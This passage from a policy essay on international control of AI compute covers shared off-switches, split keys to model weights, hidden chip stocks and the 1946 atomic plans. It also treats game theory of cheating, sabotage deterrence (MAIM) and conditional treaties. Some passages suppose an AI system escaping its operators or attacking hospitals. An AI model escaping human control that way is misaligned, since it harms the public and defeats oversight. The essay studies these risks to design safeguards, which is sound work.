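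Renting out chips gives the supplier a cruder way to cut off access, and it already works. *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, by Schneider, Patel and Nanos, discusses the argument that the United States should let Chinese companies rent chips abroad because the supplier can cut them off. A Chinese company renting a data hall in Malaysia cannot send soldiers to keep it running, but the Malaysian government can, so renting moves the problem to another host state.

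A host with good laboratories could try to bypass a chip's security features or extract its secret keys. If each chip needed separate work, unlocking thousands of them would take time, but a shared design flaw might let the host unlock them all at once. Shared switches would also create a new target, because a criminal who stole enough signing keys might be able to stop data centres in several countries.

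### Machines in several countries

States could also spread a joint project's chips across several countries so that no host has enough to continue alone. If a project had five sites with 20,000 H100s each, a host that seized one site would get only a fifth of the chips. But at 40 per cent use, those chips could still perform 10^26 operations in about five months. Spreading the chips would slow a host that broke away and give the others time to respond with the 80,000 chips they still held.

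Companies already serve customers from data centres in many countries, but training one large model across those centres is harder because the chips have to exchange results regularly, and long distances slow this down. Researchers are working on methods that need less communication. The OECD-hosted article *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* describes a project by France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol in which each country's computers would contribute to shared training while its data stayed in that country.

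Spreading chips across countries would do little to restrain the United States under present conditions. It hosts most of the world's AI compute, so even if it lost access to every foreign site, it would still have more than all the other members together.

### A key in five parts

States can protect a trained model by encrypting its weights and dividing the key. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret into parts so that any group of a chosen number of parts can recover it, while fewer reveal nothing. For example, if five states each held one part and the chosen number were three, any three states could recover the key together. MacAskill's plan would require six of nine founders to agree.

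Suppose the secret key is the number 7. A computer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and uses them to form the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². It gives each state one point on the curve and then deletes the curve and the key.

| State | x | Its secret number, y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 21 |
| C | 3 | 34 |
| D | 4 | 51 |
| E | 5 | 72 |

Only one curve of this form passes through any three points, so three states can find its value at x = 0, which is the key. For A, C and E, the calculation is (15 × 12 − 10 × 34 + 3 × 72) ÷ 8 = 7. Two states cannot do this, because every possible key has a curve of this form that passes through their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points give no information about the key.

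If A hosts the data centre and seizes it, A needs two more states to unlock the weights. If A persuades B, the other three can still refuse. The key can still be recovered if two states lose their parts by accident, but not if three do.

The divided key protects weights in storage, but to run the model, the chips in A's building have to decrypt the weights into their memory. Some AI chips can encrypt data in memory so that the operator can't read it, but a government with physical access and skilled engineers might get around this protection. If A copied the decrypted weights even once, it would no longer need the key. Chips can in principle compute with weights that stay encrypted, but this takes too much computation to be practical for large models.

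The key also does not control the model's answers. Once three states have unlocked the weights for medical research, A could ask the same model to look for weaknesses in B's power grid, unless something else limited its use. A could also train a new model on the answers. During training, the weights change constantly and have to stay on working chips. Other states would need to protect the site from the first day of training, because otherwise the host could copy the weights before the key was divided.

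### How complete must the count be?

None of these measures covers undeclared chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training commonly uses about 40 per cent of that. A hidden hall with 10,000 of them would perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in just under three days. In 90 days it would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is thirty times the limit but only 6 per cent of what it took to train Grok 4.

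Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The next table treats each as one H100 and shows what hidden reserves of different sizes could do.

| Hidden chips | Share of world stock | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 29 days | 3 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3 days | 3 × 10^25 |
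| 100,000 | 0.5% | 7 hours | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 42 minutes | 3 × 10^27 |

Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.95 per cent of the world's chips to rule out a hidden data hall with 10,000 of them. Current knowledge falls far short of this. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Those million are probably scattered among many owners, but nobody can yet prove that.

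Searching for data centre buildings works only for large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite pictures. One automatic classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and records would reveal most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody hid them, but sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government hid them.

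A looser limit could be enforced with a less complete count of chips. Ten thousand hidden chips would need eight years to reach MacAskill's limit of 10^27 operations, and 100,000 would need nine and a half months. But under that limit, developers could lawfully train models far larger than the draft agreement allows. Negotiators would have to choose between a strict limit that they could not fully verify and a looser one that might allow a dangerous model.

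Counting chips gets easier if states also track production, since inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. The hidden stock could then no longer grow and would slowly wear out. The main difficulty is chips made before tracking began, including those already smuggled into China.

### Why control through chips may weaken

Better algorithms make every hidden chip more useful. Scher and colleagues expect algorithmic efficiency to triple each year. After three years at that rate, the 3 × 10^25 operations from the hidden hall would achieve as much as about 8 × 10^26 today, more than Grok 4's training took. A chip count that was accurate enough when states signed an agreement might therefore be too inaccurate three years later.

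The methods that would let several countries share a training run across distant sites could also help one country hide a run of its own. Ten buildings with 1,000 chips each have as much computing power as one hall with 10,000, but satellites would probably miss all ten.

The line between training a model and using it is also blurring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. Making the attempts is inference, and takes up much of the computing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, describes how a developer could run the attempts on the 95 per cent of its chips that inspectors monitor and the rest of the training on a hidden 5 per cent. Limits on communication between servers would hardly slow this, and a power meter might show only ordinary use.

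Models can also improve their answers by computing for longer on each problem, without new training. A government with a capable model could therefore gain a lot from running thousands of copies on AI research or cyberattacks. A limit on training does not cover this, and companies and armed forces would resist checks on how they use models much more strongly than they would resist a count of their chips.

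Koopmanschap and Barten reply that as forbidden runs need less compute, the search for hidden sites suffers much more than the control of known ones. Inspectors can monitor a declared chip however small the forbidden run becomes, and if they cannot tell what the chip is doing, they can insist that it be switched off. This is technically sound, though governments would be reluctant to switch off machines that their economies use every day. Other supporters would supplement the measurements with information from insiders, because a secret project needs engineers and electricians, any of whom might talk to a foreign government or a journalist.

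Hidden chips matter less in a short halt than in a long one. If states stopped all large training for ten days after an accident, 10,000 hidden chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, less than 1 per cent of the amount used to train Grok 4. Meters and inspectors at the known sites might then give enough assurance even if some chips had not been counted. Over a halt of several years, the same hidden chips could train a series of models, with better methods each time.

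## What would rivals need if they share no law, court or market?

Meters, inspectors and off-switches can help governments discover cheating, but somebody must then make the cheater stop. The members of the Coal and Steel Community could rely on a common court, a common market and American protection. The United States and China have no such arrangements, and the United States and the Soviet Union had none in 1946, when they discussed putting atomic energy under international control.

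### The atomic plans of 1946

At the start of 1946, only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was secretly building its own with the help of spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the American bombs. The two countries and Britain had agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy. To prepare for the commission, the American government appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of the committee's report.

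The committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium and thorium mine in the world. According to Summerscales (2026), *The Race to Nonproliferation*, it would also oversee nuclear research and production, license peaceful uses and search for secret work. The committee wanted the authority to lead the world in nuclear research because inspectors who only enforced rules might not recognise a new danger. Ownership would also make inspection simpler, since any mine outside the authority would be illegal whatever its operators said they were doing. If a country seized the authority's plants on its soil, the report relied on the others having a clear warning and plants of their own, rather than on immediate punishment.

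President Truman would not give up American bombs on these terms. He chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN in June 1946, and Baruch made it much stricter. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would begin destroying its bombs only once the control system was in place. The Soviet Union depended on its veto in the Council because Western countries could usually outvote it.

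Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would give up nuclear weapons immediately and set up international control afterwards. The United States refused because, without inspections, it could not tell whether the Soviet Union had stopped building a bomb. The talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Researchers explain the Baruch Plan's failure in different ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. Oppenheimer blamed his own government. He thought Baruch had offered "a negotiating position, not a basis for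 agreement", and that Washington should have approached the Soviet leadership directly.

Baruch's changes made a refusal more likely, but they probably did not decide the outcome. The Soviet government had shown cautious interest in the earlier report, yet it was already building a bomb, and it resisted foreign inspectors for decades afterwards. Removing the veto would have gained the United States little, because no vote could have punished a great power without risking war. The dispute over who would act first better explains both refusals, because that side would have had no protection if the other then failed to do its part. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

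International control came later and in a weaker form. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. By then prospectors had found so much uranium that owning all the mines was no longer practical. In 1968 the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think this agreement became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The treaty also placed far heavier obligations on other countries than on the superpowers.

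An American plan for shared control over compute would arouse similar suspicion. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. The two sides would also have to settle again who acts first. Washington might want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it eased its chip controls, while Beijing might want the chips first. But China now has advanced models and its own chip industry, so it has more to offer than the Soviet Union had in 1946.

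### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when two sides would both benefit from a deal, but at least one could gain by breaking it later and nobody could stop it. The other side foresees this and refuses to sign, which leaves both worse off. Sincere promises do not solve the problem, because a later government may be tempted to break them and do so.

A simple game shows how much depends on detection. Suppose every month the United States and China each decide whether to keep a limit on AI training or secretly exceed it. The numbers stand for how much each government values the result.

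| | China keeps the limit | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **The US keeps the limit** | 3 for each | US 0, China 5 |
| **The US cheats** | US 5, China 0 | 1 for each |

If the two governments played only once, both would cheat, because cheating brings 5 instead of 3 against a partner who keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 against a partner who cheats. Each would end up with 1, although both could have had 3 by keeping the limit.

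If the game continues indefinitely, each government can threaten to abandon the limit for good if it detects the other cheating. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to the next month compared with this one. With a δ of 0.9, a benefit next month counts for 90 per cent as much as the same benefit now. Leaders have a lower δ if they are impatient or expect the agreement to collapse anyway. Let k be the number of months a government can cheat before the other side finds out.

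Keeping the limit is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A cheater gets 5 a month for k months and 1 a month after that, which is worth (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is therefore at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 0.5.

Faster detection can make up for a good deal of impatience. If detection takes one month, δ must be at least 0.5. If it takes four months, δ must be at least 0.84, the fourth root of 0.5. A government with a δ of 0.9 would keep the limit if inspectors could find cheating within six months, but a government with a δ of 0.7 would keep it only if they could find cheating within one month.

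This calculation assumes that the cheater's payoff drops back to 1 once the other side finds out. That assumption fails if the cheater has by then gained a decisive lead, which its rival can neither match nor resist. The cheater then keeps receiving 5 each round, so cheating is worth 5/(1 − δ). This is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating for every possible δ, so no amount of patience makes the agreement hold.

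Even a chance of such a lead makes cooperation harder to sustain. If cheating brings a decisive lead with probability p and otherwise ends in the usual punishment, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/(2(1 − p)).

| Chance of a decisive lead before detection | δ needed if detection takes one month | δ needed if detection takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
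| 50% or more | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |

Slow detection also gives the cheater more time to build a lead, so the two problems would probably grow together. Nobody knows how likely a decisive lead is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who fear that AI could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines, and the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. But governments act on what they believe, and fear of a decisive lead could be enough to prevent a deal.

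A crisis could change the payoffs. After watching an AI system escape its operators, leaders might see a secret training run as a danger to their own country. If they valued it at 2 instead of 5, neither would want to cheat if the other kept the limit. Each would still fear getting 0 if the other cheated, so they would mainly need reassurance, which is easier to provide than deterrence. But leaders may not react this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

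### Substitutes for a common legal order

States without a common court have other ways to make promises credible. One is mutual vulnerability, in which each side can do the other unbearable harm even after being attacked. It works if neither side can escape the danger and both know it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's weapons. The main objection is that advanced AI might end this balance by finding hidden missiles or making missile defence far more effective. An agreement on compute would then lose what made it credible just when governments most needed it.

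Rivals can also exchange concessions in small steps. This works only if they can divide the deal and check each part before moving on, and if the later parts are worth more than the gain from cheating early. Suppose the training limit covers a tenth of each side's compute for four months, then all of it. A government that cheated during the first stage would gain only a tenth as much but lose the whole later deal. If detection takes four months, the δ needed to get through this stage falls from 0.84 to about 0.55.

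The threshold returns to 0.84 when the limit covers everything, so a government that keeps an easy promise might still break a harder one. Small steps still help build some trust. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that in late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that only humans should decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* suggests protocols for alarms from automated military systems and a direct line for calming such incidents. Each side would benefit from these even if the other did little else.

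A third party can hold something valuable until both sides have done what they promised. In January 1981 the United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations, and Iran was holding 52 American hostages. Algeria mediated a deal in which the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England. The bank began to pay out the money after Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran. States could deposit money, chips or parts of a key to model weights in a similar way.

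Such a deposit must be worth more than the cheater's gain, and it is hard to think of one that would outweigh a decisive lead in AI. The holder must also be able to resist pressure from both sides, and few countries could resist the United States or China for long. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American export controls drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the contest over chips.

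Arbitration needs both sides' consent and works best on a narrow question. The 1981 settlement between the United States and Iran created a tribunal in The Hague, with three members chosen by each country and three from other countries, and set aside $1 billion of Iran's money to pay successful American claims. Companies also use arbitration against governments. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, reports that the Chinese owner of a Dutch chipmaker is seeking up to $8 billion from the Netherlands over a national security intervention.

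Arbitrators could decide who pays after a state seizes a shared data centre, but they could not make a great power give it back. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in favour of Nicaragua and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected an arbitration tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. A case can also last years, while a secret training run could break a strict limit within days.

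Members may also keep an agreement because they would lose continuing benefits by leaving. In Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny essential inputs to countries that stayed outside. This incentive works only if the other members can withhold the benefits and the departing state cannot replace them. A country that had already stockpiled chips and copied the best models would lose less by leaving. Hatz also reports the criticism that a club of advanced countries could deepen the divide between rich and poor, as the nuclear treaties have done.

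### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. They argue that a state seeking supremacy through superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it controls the system or loses control of it. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project, and they think the prospect of sabotage should discourage states from starting one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

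A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly damage training data, alter model weights or make chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If this was not enough, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

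Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a state could not protect its AI project. Data centres above ground are exposed to hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. To avoid unintended wars, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, put large data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate ordinary AI services from dangerous projects.

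MAIM could even lead governments to pool control over compute. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a more stable form of deterrence, and a government that feared secret sabotage might prefer a shared switch. Sabotage is the only substitute for a shared law, court or market that could destroy a cheater's lead before it became decisive.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out demanding conditions for rivals to restrain one another by threat. States must define forbidden activity clearly, be able to monitor it and tell one another where the limits are. They also need the means and the will to carry out the threat. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival states observe and interfere with the work.

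Better defences would upset that balance. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence promising but warn that it could become dangerously unstable. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. They think war would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself explosively.

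Such a moment may be hard to recognise, because AI may do more and more of its own development without crossing any obvious threshold. Governments might act too late if they waited for unmistakable evidence, but acting on a suspicion might start a war over an ordinary product.

### What existing international law offers

Most of the open attacks that MAIM threatens would be illegal, and the training runs they targeted would probably be lawful. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. According to an article in Just Security, the International Court of Justice has said that this ban and the laws of war apply to all weapons, whatever their technology. A missile strike on a data centre would clearly count as force, and a cyberattack that physically destroyed its equipment probably would too.

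No general rule of international law limits the size of a training run. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* explains that a state is responsible only for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaches one of its obligations. Both requirements cause difficulty here, because a private company's experiment is not automatically an act of its government, and an AI system may do harm that nobody instructed it to do.

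The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1949 that states have a duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of foreign states. If an escaped AI system in a Texas data centre attacked French hospitals and the American government knew but did nothing, France could argue that the United States had broken this duty. It could demand compensation and an end to the attacks, and could respond with proportionate measures such as suspending trade commitments. But it would have no right to enter the data centre or decide how its chips were used afterwards.

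Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treat warnings from technology executives as a reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and other experts had already published statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatories, and planned to take up AI as well. Such statements can reduce disagreement about the rules, but they give no one the power to enforce those rules.

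The UN Security Council has much stronger powers on paper. Once it finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions and authorise force, and all UN members must carry out its binding decisions. After the Gulf War of 1991 it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws against the spread of such weapons to terrorists. It could use the same powers to order a country to close a data centre, to ban chip exports to that country, or to require all states to register large clusters.

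The Council could not impose any of this on the United States or China. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and both countries hold a veto. The Council also depends on member states to supply troops and enforce sanctions. It would be most useful if a dangerous system were running in a country without a veto and both powers wanted it switched off. Once Washington and Beijing had agreed on a rule, the Council could also extend it to all other countries.

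### The United States, China and the chip suppliers

The United States and China would not need a deal equally. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses game theory to explain why a one-sided slowdown fails. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* comes closer to the opposite view. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy, so the United States could regulate its own companies and probably stay ahead.

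If this is right, Washington can safely show some restraint without an agreement, but it also has less reason to give China a say over American data centres. China has a stronger interest in shared control than the United States does, but less to offer in return. Its best leverage may lie outside AI, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, which the electronics industry needs.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing towards superintelligence. They find little public sign of it, and they cite research that traces the story of such a race mainly to American politicians and companies. The Chinese government may therefore be less tempted to cheat than the US government assumes. But China could start racing because it believes the United States already is, and the two would then face the problem in the game even though neither had wanted a race.

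Countries that supply the chip industry could provide some of the missing enforcement. Trager (2026), an Oxford researcher writing in Foreign Affairs, suggests that they refuse to supply states with poor AI safety rules. The Netherlands could withhold lithography machines, Germany optical equipment and South Korea memory chips, while Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials for chipmaking. This would slow the growth of those states' compute but leave their existing data centres running.

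It would also be much easier to use against China than against the United States. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military support and would hesitate to cut off American companies even after an American system had caused a disaster. The Australian Institute of International Affairs thinks that middle powers can draft standards and bring others together but cannot enforce a pause. That is probably true of any single middle power, though the Netherlands alone could seriously damage American expansion plans if it were willing to accept the consequences.

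Customers could apply pressure faster than suppliers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members to require safety tests before release and independent audits for access to their markets. Companies that did not meet these requirements would lose revenue immediately. But businesses in the importing countries would also lose AI services they used, so the threat would be hard to sustain without good alternatives.

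### Standards without inspectors

Trager sees little hope at present for a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. He proposes an international standards body that leaders could set up within months. It would write safety standards, which each government would put into its own law. The body would certify countries that met the standards, identify those that did not and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries. The plan builds on Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), which proposed certifying countries instead of individual companies.

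The standards could forbid models that pose serious biological risks and require companies to accept outside safety evaluations. Governments would also have to ensure that AI systems developed their successors only under strict supervision, and that people could stop the process. The body could read published laws to see whether a country had adopted the rules, and get compliance data from leading developers and the companies that rent them computing power. It would not send international inspectors into companies.

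Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It examines whether governments regulate their banks properly and publicly lists those that don't. Banks often stop doing business with blacklisted countries because they fear large fines and losing access to dollar payments. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. It also adopted new rules within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, so such a body can react quickly to a crisis.

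Other writers also favour modest arrangements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects several overlapping institutions, because the problems and actors are too varied for one global body. Tech Policy Press's *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes that auditors test models against a neutral technical organisation's standards before release. Lee's *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* suggests that emergency contacts may be the minimum common ground, since any global agreement could take years.

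Political conditions favour an institution with limited powers. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a series of Chinese proposals for international AI governance and Washington's distrust of multilateral forums. According to Völkerrechtsblog, China became the first major power to propose a dedicated international AI institution in July 2025. A standards body without inspectors would avoid China's objection to outside access to model weights and might soften American opposition to global regulation.

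Trager's model may not work against great powers. Countries fear the FATF's blacklist because banks need dollars, and the United States, which controls access to them, supports the system. No outside power could threaten the United States in the same way over AI. Even in finance, the FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist it.

Money laundering also differs from a secret training run because most governments want to stop criminals from using their banks. The FATF mainly has to make those governments try harder. In an AI race, the government itself might order the forbidden run, and its published laws would not reveal it. Trager's body could do much to restrain careless companies, but it would leave the commitment problem between Washington and Beijing largely unsolved.

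The main argument for binding control is that a single hidden project could be enough to give one country a decisive lead or release a system that nobody can stop. The financial system, by contrast, can survive a good deal of money laundering while standards slowly improve. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a moratorium, make the related argument that a treaty without verification would be worthless because each side would fear the other's secret work. Inspectors with a right of entry would detect cheating sooner, and a shared off-switch would reduce what a cheater could gain before the others responded.

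Binding control would address the danger better, but it would require rivals to accept the exposure that the United States and the Soviet Union refused in 1946. A standards body is more likely to be created, and it would be enough to deal with many cases of misuse and with failures of shared infrastructure. It could also collect the data on large clusters that inspectors would later need. But governments could come to treat certification as proof of safety and then feel less pressure to accept inspections.

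## How could an agreement be written before the crisis that activates it?

States that refuse binding control over their data centres today might still accept it for an emergency that may never come. In a standby agreement, states negotiate the terms before a crisis, but the main duties begin only when a condition named in the text, called a trigger, is met. The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing rules work this way, so its members do not have to negotiate during a crisis.

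### Why states might agree in advance

A government gives up little on the day it signs a promise about a future emergency, because nobody has to switch off a machine yet. No government knows whose company will cause the accident or which country it will hurt, so each can treat the agreement as insurance. Chatham House adds that in calm times states can separate agreeing on a text, formally accepting it and carrying it out, which a crisis would force them to do together. They can show that they are preparing without spending money or settling the most disputed questions.

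The insurance argument is weaker for AI than it was for oil. As the largest host of AI compute, the United States already knows that a halt to large training runs would mainly hurt American companies. Its interest in signing depends on how much it fears an accident it could not contain alone.

Chatham House calls agreements written in advance "off-the-shelf" strategies and sets three requirements for them. States must fix the core beforehand, including the main duties, the technical language and, in general terms, how to handle violations. The rest should be modules that they can adapt to the crisis and amend later. They should use existing enforcement bodies, either alone or alongside new ones. But Chatham House would let drafters postpone the hard questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the text. Rivals disagree most about these questions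 when negotiating over compute, so postponing them could leave ministers with little agreed beyond the preamble.

Its example of drafting in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which commits states to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that strongly warm the climate. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment years before enough governments were ready to accept one. Alongside the official talks, negotiators also held informal discussions where they could try out ideas without committing their governments.

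The Kigali Amendment shows that an early draft can save time, but no disaster activated it. It also amended an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which already had reporting rules, trade restrictions and a fund for poorer countries, while AI compute has no such treaty to build on. The US Senate approved the amendment only in 2022, so the early draft sped up the negotiations but not ratification.

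Private groups have begun drafting AI agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, offers governments sample text in case they come to see superintelligence as a danger. Its writers call it illustrative and say they are not well versed in international law.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, first described its proposal for a conditional AI treaty in Time magazine in November 2024. Countries including at least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. The proposal built on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended. Under such a commitment, a developer or government promises to act if tests find a specified dangerous capability.

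Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, worked out the details in March 2025. Their treaty has two levels:

- Ordinary oversight begins as soon as the treaty is in force. It covers every model, civilian or military, whose training uses more than a set amount of compute. Public testers examine the model during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies report how much compute their customers use.
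- The pause begins only if AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse. The member states must then make sure that its development stops.

The institutes would also set and revise the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues name no figure, but the earlier proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would reach the lowest of these in about a month, and reaching the highest in the same time would take 10,000 H100s. An international research institute would get no exemption from the threshold, unlike the single world laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed.

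The design depends heavily on the institutes' judgement. Scholefield and colleagues report that the science of testing is immature and that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's score. They cite the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They note that China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Their recommendations include no voting rule for when the American and Chinese testers disagree, and no rule for ending a pause.

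Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may respond only to concrete harm. They therefore want to require companies to report incidents, and allow citizens to do so, so that evidence builds up before a catastrophe.

### What a drafter has to decide

A trigger can depend on harm that has happened, on what a model can do, or on a vote.

| Trigger | Example | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
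|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harm | 100 deaths in two countries | After the damage | States may dispute the cause |
| Tested capability | A model helps novices make a pathogen in a controlled trial | Before the damage, if somebody runs the test | A test may not predict behaviour in real use |
| Vote | Two thirds of members declare an emergency | When enough governments are worried | Rivals vote for their own advantage |

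Governments can probably agree most easily on a trigger based on harm, because they can count deaths and set the threshold far above the number in any normal year. But a harm trigger comes too late to prevent the first disaster, and it would not be activated by one state suddenly taking the lead in AI.

A capability trigger could activate the agreement earlier if governments agreed on what to test. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called for an international agreement on clear, verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed on only one limit, which concerned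 military decisions.

Fast progress also makes it hard to choose an AI capability as the trigger. If a drafter in 2025 had chosen the ability to break into well-defended government systems, Anthropic's Mythos would have met the condition in April 2026. The next models would probably have met it too, making the emergency permanent. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade any minister, such as a randomised trial of whether a model lets non-experts make a biological weapon. Such a trial would be more convincing than a benchmark score but slower.

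A vote can deal with events nobody foresaw, but it brings back the politics that the trigger was meant to avoid, as when ministers refused to declare a coal crisis in 1959. The three triggers can also be combined. For example, harm or a test result could start a short halt automatically, and only a vote could extend it.

Someone other than the state where the incident began must then declare that the condition is met. The IEA's secretariat can identify an oil shortage from supply figures, but an AI incident requires a judgement about cause, so a panel of experts from several countries would be more credible than a single office. After the panel's declaration, action can either wait for approval or, as in the IEA, go ahead unless enough members stop it. Going ahead by default suits an emergency better because absent or undecided governments cannot delay the response.

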